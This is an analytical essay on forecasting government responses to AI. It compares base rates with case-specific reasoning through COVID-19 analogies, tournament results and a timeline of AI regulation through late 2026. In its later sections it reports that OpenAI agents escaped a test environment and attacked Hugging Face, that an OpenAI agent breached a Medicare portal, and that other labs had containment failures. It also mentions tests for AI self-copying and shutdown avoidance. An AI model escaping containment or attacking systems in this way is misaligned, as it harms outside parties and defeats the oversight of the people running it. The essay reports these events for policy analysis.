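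| Governments accept huge costs once deaths mount | Lockdowns | Drastic measures after an AI disaster |
| Governments pay for a technical remedy | Vaccines | Large budgets for alignment research |

The FDA's limits on COVID-19 tests support two very different forecasts. An exact description of the limits, as a rule about hospital laboratories in February 2020, implies nothing about AI. A forecaster has to generalise to learn anything from them, and can do so in many ways.

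The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example of this problem in 1955. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman proposed that we prefer terms people have long used in successful predictions. By that standard, neither "restricts new technology at great cost" nor "does exactly the wrong thing" deserves much confidence until someone has tried it on other cases.

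Selecting the evidence makes matters worse. Suppose a reader gives even odds to two theories: that governments are mostly clumsy, and that they will pay almost any price to contain a danger. Suppose also that FDA's rule is equally likely under both, that lockdowns are three times as likely under the second theory, and that the lack of a gain-of-function ban is three times as likely under the first. (The figures are invented.) The odds for the second theory after all three pieces of evidence are

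1 × 3 × 1/3 = 1,

so the reader should still consider the theories equally likely. But someone who heard only about lockdowns would put the second theory at 75 per cent, and someone who heard only about gain-of-function research would put it at 25. Both would have reasoned correctly from what they heard.

### Fixing the question first

A forecaster can limit this freedom by choosing the question before looking at the answer, and by wording it to apply to both the pandemic and AI. "Did governments respond badly?" is too vague, because anyone can decide afterwards what counts as bad. A usable question specifies which event starts the response period, which actions count, and when the period ends.

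Ngo's description does poorly if the question is whether governments held back the most important new technology of the pandemic for more than a year. That technology was the mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions instead of a weakened virus, and regulators approved it within a year. Yudkowsky's default also fails if the question is whether most governments imposed costly restrictions within three months of the WHO's declaration, because they did.

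The table shows whether the British government acted in time each time the danger grew over several waves of Covid-19, based on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's findings. The verdicts in the last column simplify those findings.

| Wave | What the government did | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| First, March 2020 | Ordered a lockdown a week late | No |
| Second, autumn 2020 | Imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, then a lockdown on 5 November | No |
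| Alpha, late 2020 | Waited until infections were critical | No |
| Delta, 2021 | Postponed the end of restrictions while more people got vaccinated | Yes |
| Omicron, winter 2021 | Relied mainly on vaccines and took a risk that the variant would be severe | Partly |

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of success next time by adding one success and one failure to the record. After three failures in a row, it gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or one in five, so the government's success with Delta was a mild surprise. The government was late twice more after tens of thousands of deaths, which suggests that a single warning may not be enough. Its later success suggests that institutions can learn, but the government learned from repeated waves of nearly the same threat, months apart, and each wave left it able to try again.

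This test has its own weaknesses, since the Inquiry judged the decisions with hindsight and its job was to find faults. Whoever writes the question can also still favour one side by choosing the starting point. The next table shows how long Britain and New Zealand took to order a national lockdown, measured from three different starting points.

| Clock starts with | Britain | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
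| WHO's declaration of 30 January | 53 days | 55 days |
| First confirmed case in the country | 52 days | 26 days |
| First known death in the country | 18 days | 4 days before it |

Britain was slightly quicker than New Zealand by the first measure of response time and much slower by the other two. New Zealand had by far the better result, so a forecaster who had committed to the first measure would have avoided cherry-picking but still measured the wrong thing.

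Because many countries faced the same virus, researchers could use data to choose among the three measures of delay. They could calculate all three for the 34 countries in Chen and colleagues' sample and see which best predicts excess deaths, allowing for differences in age and health. They could select the measure using half of the countries and check it on the rest. Sweden would need separate treatment because it never ordered a national lockdown.

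A forecaster would then have to choose an equivalent starting point for AI, such as the first expert warnings, the first serious accident or the first deaths. Much of the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky depends on this choice. Yudkowsky's default forecast concerns what governments do before anybody has died, while the lockdowns that Ngo cited came after people had begun to die in large numbers. Both forecasts could be correct for different periods, because governments might do almost nothing before the first AI disaster and then impose drastic restrictions within weeks of it.

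## Forecasting experiments and tournaments, from wars to AI

Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had to give a probability for a question with a deadline, so nobody can score their forecasts. Forecasting researchers avoid this problem by collecting numerical answers before participants can know the outcome and checking them afterwards. Some of their experiments compare people who reason from past cases with people who don't. Apart from the work on construction costs, these comparisons are the most direct tests of the outside view.

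### Analogies for eight conflicts

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong wrote disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, from a nurses' pay dispute to a threat of war between two countries over river water. Participants read how each conflict had developed and chose from a short list what the parties did next. Their 2004 paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing.

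Using precedent in a more disciplined way improved forecasts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecast, so the experts could not overrule their own analogies. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided experts. The figure rose to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Collaboration between experts did not improve accuracy.

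The experts working alone made only about 60 forecasts with analogies and 96 without, so a 14-point gap could arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The 60 per cent figure may also be due more to the experts than to the method, because someone who has lived through a similar dispute knows things that a list of precedents leaves out.

Green also tested role play, which uses no precedents. He had 492 people, many of them students, act out the parties in the same conflicts, and 62 per cent of the resulting forecasts were right. Role play belongs to the inside view, since it predicts a decision from the positions of the people involved. Structured precedent beat unaided opinion, but modelling the case through role play did at least as well as precedent. Role play would be harder to use for a crisis over advanced AI, because someone would have to play the AI system and nobody knows how it would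 behave.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, produced far more data. It competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a president would still be in office on a certain date. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The most accurate 2 per cent of the project's forecasters became known as superforecasters.

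Some volunteers took a training module of less than an hour. Its ten-item checklist began with comparison classes, another name for reference classes. The module also taught people to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that over four years the training improved Brier scores (the average squared error of a set of forecasts) by 6 to 11 per cent compared with a control group.

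Suppose an untrained forecaster gives 55 per cent to something that then happens. The squared error is 0.45², or about 0.20. An 11 per cent improvement reduces it to 0.18, the same error as a forecast of 58 per cent. The gain is small, but it took little effort. Because the module taught several skills together, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from base rates.

Many of the forecasting questions were about what governments would do, so their subject matter is closer to institutional responses than anything in the construction data. But most of the questions closed within a year and concerned familiar events such as elections, ceasefires and resignations. Forecasters can find dozens of precedents for such events, but none for a first treaty on superintelligent AI.

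Forecasts that are accurate on average can still be poor in some areas. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts in 12 domains, found that events happened about as often as market prices implied. But the same study found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) argues that pooling different subjects can hide large differences in accuracy.

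### The Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about the dangers facing humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes this event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers hoped this design would use the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement.

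The AI experts and superforecasters did not agree. The median expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2 per cent. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The two groups may have differed because the superforecasters started from a base rate and the experts from a model of AI. But the base rate of extinction depends heavily on which centuries one counts. Laplace's rule of thumb gives a chance of 1 in 3,002 per century, or 0.03 per cent, if the record covers the roughly 3,000 centuries humans have existed. If it covers only the past 20, on the grounds that only organised societies are comparable, the chance is 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent. Both groups' medians lie between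 these figures, so someone could defend either median as a base rate, and the real disagreement must be about whether AI belongs in the record.

The Forecasting Research Institute then studied the disagreement directly in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, with 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much.

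Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics relied on an outside view, the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group expected AI to break that pattern.

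### How the near-term forecasts scored

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
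|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the results had a common cause, the rapid improvement of large language models, so the ratio for any one of them, between two and four to one, is a fairer measure of how much all four should change anyone's mind. The experts were also surprised, since they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

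By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters were more cautious and came closer on both questions. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

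Individually, neither superforecasters nor experts beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes part of the rules' success to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

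The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on any of the long-term risks. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not consistently expect more or less danger than the least accurate quarter, so these scores do not show who is right about catastrophe.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the institute has since set up. Its 339 experts, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters, answer new questions every month or so. One early question was when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at about 20 per cent by 2030. The median expert put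 it at 60 per cent by 2040.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the base rate for solving Millennium Prize Problems. Only one of the seven problems had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began in 2000, which implies a chance of about 18 per cent that another will be solved in the next five years. Mayland rejected this count because the problems are much older than the prizes, averaging roughly a century. Seven problems over a century make 700 problem-years, and one solution in that time implies only a 4 per cent chance that any of the six open problems will be solved in five years.

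Mayland nevertheless settled on 40 per cent by 2030. He gave the most weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the problems. He also considered how fast AI was improving. Adjusting a base rate with these details of the case brought his forecast closer to what happened than the panel's medians were.

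OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several computer programs the next day. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Metaculus forecast for a proof was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as late as July. Mowshowitz adds that many people on the site rarely update their forecasts, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

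The answer to the panel's question depends on an institution as well as on mathematics. The Clay institute recognises a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute took about seven years to award the prize for the only problem solved before 2026. Mayland therefore gave only a 2 per cent chance for 2027, and that forecast should score well even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated how fast they would advance, but Mayland's forecast of how long the institute would take looks sound.

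Forecasts of AI's practical abilities have also fallen behind. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, judged by how long they take skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the panel received the question on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the pace METR had measured since 2019. On 8 May METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

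The superforecasters seem to have learned from such surprises. In 2022 they expected slower AI progress than the experts did. By spring 2026 their median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. They had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In one survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task fell by 13 years to 2047. Forecasters who fully account for the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that people have been reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues caution,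 however, that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's accuracy, and that estimates depend heavily on the question's definition of AGI.

### Questions about governments

These forecasts mainly test the outside view of technology. Far fewer questions about how governments will respond to AI have answers. One was whether the United States would enact a law that substantively regulated AI before 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* puts the crowd's estimate at 1 per cent in both June and December 2025, and Congress passed no such law. The crowd's estimate for new or expanded AI export controls in 2025 fell from 55 per cent in May to 10 per cent in December, so forecasters had apparently expected more action than they saw.

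In spring 2026, the panel's median expert and median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The experts put the chance at 25 per cent by 2028 and 75 per cent by 2034.

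These figures imply that the chance of a restriction in any given year, if none has come before, is about 11 per cent until the end of 2028, 18 per cent for the next two years and 16 per cent after that. The experts seem to have treated government action as arriving at a fairly steady rate, even though they expected AI to keep improving.

Panellists who expected a late restriction relied largely on precedent, arguing that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it. Those who expected an early one pointed to details of the case. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and new European regulatory powers would take effect in August 2026.

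The survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Scorers must therefore record that the forecast event did not happen, although the government did something very similar years before the panel's median date. A narrow question makes scoring possible, but it can miss the kind of response a forecaster most wants to know about.

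Other questions depend on both technology and regulation. The panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would double each year, which gives 2.2 per cent in 2027 and 17.3 per cent in 2030. He thought the experts paid too little attention to manufacturing limits and to the need to deal with regulators city by city. The 2027 result will be a useful test of whether slow institutions delay the technology's spread.

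Even with historical data, forecasts about governments can be very uncertain. In Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts studied a reference class of past innovations. They then estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11 to 61 per cent.

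In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them on technical questions, where they could extrapolate trends, and that extrapolation does not work for politics. Her main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI agents and the growth of spending on training. He also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda, separate internets for rival ideologies and AI that shifted people's political views, but these mostly did not happen. In a later scenario, *AI 2027*, he predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories together by mid-2026, but they still compete.

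Nardo takes these misses as evidence that politics is hard to predict. They are also evidence for using base rates, because Kokotajlo forecast political and cultural changes, and predicting "no change" would have beaten him on all four. The same rule would have failed on almost all of his technical forecasts.

### Slow institutions and a faster process

Base rates will probably keep working for some political questions. A legislature has a fixed calendar and rules that let opponents delay a bill, and a treaty needs many governments to ratify it. Faster AI does not shorten these steps by itself. A prediction that a proposed law will not pass this year will usually be right, for the same reason that the no-change rule did well in the Persuasion Tournament.

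However, a base rate measured per year goes out of date when the events that prompt action become more frequent. Suppose that there has been one serious AI incident a year and that each has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a binding rule. (The figures are invented.) The chance of a rule within five years appears to be

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41.

If the number of incidents doubles every year, the next five years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 of them. The chance becomes

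1 − 0.9^62 = 0.999.

The base rate per incident is the same in both calculations. A forecaster can therefore keep the outside view and still allow for acceleration by counting responses per incident instead of per year. The second figure is too high, though, because it treats every incident as an independent chance of a response. A parliament can't debate 32 incidents separately in one year, and the public may grow used to them.

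Acceleration also changes how much a typical response achieves. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months to pass, then by the time it passes that length has grown by a factor of

2^(T/d).

For a law that takes two years, the factor is about 11 if the doubling time is seven months and 64 if it is four months. A forecaster could use past legislation to predict the law's date exactly and still be badly wrong about whether it covered the systems then in use. The concerned group's expectation of rapid change is therefore an objection to the outside view, because the usual delay can become far more dangerous even if institutions are no slower than before.

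Governments can sometimes act without a new law. The June order on Anthropic's models used existing export-control powers, just as the Federal Reserve used existing lending powers in 2008. The record of legislation and treaties provides little evidence of how often officials will use such powers, so forecasters should put emergency orders in a separate reference class.

Researchers could test these ideas on many more questions now that AI systems can make good forecasts cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's benchmark (De Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less traditional questions. These include conditional questions, such as how a particular AI accident would change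 the chance of a treaty. Forecasts of this kind are hard to score because if the accident never happens, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

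## Government responses to AI from 2023 to 2026

Governments have been responding to modern AI since 2023, long enough to check some forecasts about them. Two of these forecasts came out of an argument about COVID-19. Yudkowsky forecast that governments would not react, and Ngo suggested that they might restrict AI sharply. Earlier crises suggest a third forecast, that governments react late, only in part and with whatever powers they already have.

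### Three predictions in checkable form

Worded so that someone could get them wrong, the predictions are:

- **No advance rules.** When an AI agent first breaks into outside computer systems on its own initiative, the government has no binding rules in force for the most capable models.
- **Sharp restriction.** The government keeps a leading model off the market, or stops its development, on safety grounds for at least 90 days.
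- **Late and partial response.** The government's strictest action comes after a public demonstration of danger, covers only some developers or uses, and relies on powers it already had.

The cut-off for advance rules is June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Families of chatbot users who killed themselves began suing AI companies in 2024, and counting those deaths as the first serious harm would move the cut-off two years earlier.

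### Laws and institutes before the break-ins

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority became the first Western regulator to act against it, using European privacy law that was already years old. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made some changes and restored the service four weeks later.

China had binding rules on generative AI by 15 August 2023. Companies offering it to the public were responsible for the content it produced, and services able to sway public opinion needed a security assessment. The rules were mainly about political content, but they show that a government can regulate a new kind of AI in less than nine months if no legislature or court obstructs it.

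In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, Trump spent much of 2025 and early 2026 keeping the federal government away from the AI industry and trying to stop states from regulating it.

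International summits on AI produced voluntary commitments but no binding rules. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year.

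The European Union went furthest in regulating AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models. The Act became law in August 2024, and these duties applied from August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these developers was due to start in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

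American states regulated some of what the federal government had not. California's governor vetoed a strict safety bill in September 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, which since January 2026 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025. Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

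In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* notes that the Department of Commerce had until 11 March 2026 to list the "onerous" ones. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. A median across "governments" would hide this conflict between states that were adding rules and a federal government that was trying to remove them.

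### The June order and Anthropic's two models

Federal policy changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Trump first delayed a planned order on advanced models, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a reduced version on 2 June.

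*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) made the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models were powerful enough to be covered. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It stated that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

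Ten days later the Department of Commerce used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and people defending allied countries' computer systems. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that these organisations had "appropriate safeguards" in place, and he also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

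According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Biden's officials had briefly put model weights on the list of controlled items. Trump rescinded that rule in 2025, though it would have fitted this case best, and a year later his administration needed a similar power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the remaining law had to be stretched to fit the case. One difficulty is that the department itself had said that potential access to controlled information does not count as releasing it.

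On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order of its own. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The R Street Institute, which usually favours light regulation, likewise described the directive to Anthropic as the compulsory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. Because one think tank is left-leaning and the other favours free markets, partisan dislike of Trump is a less likely explanation for their criticism.

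The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Just Security, a law and policy forum, sees the June order as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Secrecy also makes predictions about the policy harder to score. If officials have privately held back a model for more than 90 days, the public may not know that the prediction of sharp restriction has come true.

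Yudkowsky had also predicted that a government that did react would probably do exactly the wrong thing in some specific way. The directive came close to this when it took a defensive tool away from allied cyber defenders because attackers might misuse it. But officials corrected the worst of this within two weeks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The dates come from the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own. Early accounts described one or two agents, but in late August METR found that about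 700 had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Members of Congress responded by writing letters. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July and complained that the company had apparently failed to notice the attack as it happened. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, published a letter asking for the agents' logs. OpenAI's reply on 31 August did not include them, and Casar called it insufficient. TechSpot reports that in September Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, set OpenAI deadlines to answer further questions, and Hawley opened an investigation.

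By 24 August, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's work on American policy, said companies' voluntary reports had proven insufficient and called for compulsory ones.

The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law.

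A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies, which are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). If the companies meet the first deadline, they will have auditors about five and a half months after the break-in. That is similar to the five months governments took to adopt the two Chernobyl treaties, although those treaties were legally binding.

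California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can enforce only the law that was in force when the harm occurred, but a judgment against OpenAI could change how every developer behaves.

The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows that the government was still planning its rules in November. Much of the delay came before officials knew about the breach.

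### Bills in Congress and talks with China

Congress already had many proposals when the break-in became public. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, so they must have drafted most of it earlier. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, in which people often develop proposals before the problem that gets them considered.

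Congress did not pass a law during this window. By mid-September the Senate had a bill to require an AI "kill switch", a proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Hawley, but senators expected none of them to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), published the same day, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing the leaders of both parties for a vote. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

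*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only proposal with a Republican backer.

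Unpassed bills lapse when the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Only about 2 per cent of the bills introduced in recent Congresses became law. A proposal with this much public attention has a better chance than that, but a forecaster would need strong evidence to put it at 50 per cent.

Talks between the United States and China moved faster than Congress but put less in writing. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel came about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas the nuclear hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In November, after Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice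 of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

### How long each response took

The table gives the first formal response to four events. Officials may have acted privately before these dates, and the 31 July letter may not have been the first about Hugging Face.

| Event | First formal response | Wait | Binding rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
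| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | Italian privacy order, 31 March 2023 | 4 months | China after 8½ months, EU after 32 months |
| Announcement of Mythos, April 2026 | US executive order, 2 June 2026 | About 2 months | 18 days of export controls on one company |
| Medicare breach, June 2026 | Australian government told in September | About 3 months before any response was possible | None reported by November |
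| Break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed 16 July 2026 | Letter from members of the House, 31 July | 15 days | None by 5 December |

Governments' first responses to AI used to take months and now take days, although a letter requires much less of a government than a privacy order does. The wait for binding rules has not shortened in the same way. China issued the quickest rules for a whole industry, while the quickest American action applied to a single company and ended within three weeks.

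The next table scores the three predictions for four governments. A full match gets one point and a partial match gets half a point. For the prediction of a late and partial response, a partial match means the government's strictest action had only one or two of the three features.

| Government | No advance rules | Sharp restriction | Late and partial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | 1 | ½ | 1 |
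| European Union | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| California | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| China | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | **1** | **1** | **2½** |

The prediction of a late and partial response scores highest, but it was also the easiest to satisfy. Almost every regulation is partial, so it earned three of its points and half-points easily. If only full matches count, it ties with the prediction of no advance rules at one point each, and the prediction of sharp restriction scores zero.

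With a cut-off of early 2024, the score for no advance rules would rise from 1 to 2, because the European and Californian rules were not yet in force, though Biden's order was. Yudkowsky could add that he was forecasting preparation for AGI, and that a law requiring companies to publish safety plans may turn out to help as little as the pandemic plans of 2019 did, but nobody can score that version of the forecast yet.

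The events of June partly support Ngo's reading. An administration hostile to regulation forced a company to withdraw its best models before they had caused any known disaster, which few people would have predicted in 2025. The restriction was severe, but it failed the test because it lasted 18 days rather than the required 90. A forecaster who had written "at least two weeks" would have scored a full point.

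The forecast that government would respond late and through existing powers was clearly the best of the three for the United States. It was mostly wrong for Europe, where the EU wrote a new law in advance and then struggled to apply it on time. A single median for "how institutions respond to AI" would describe neither government well.

### Whether a warning shot would change the pattern

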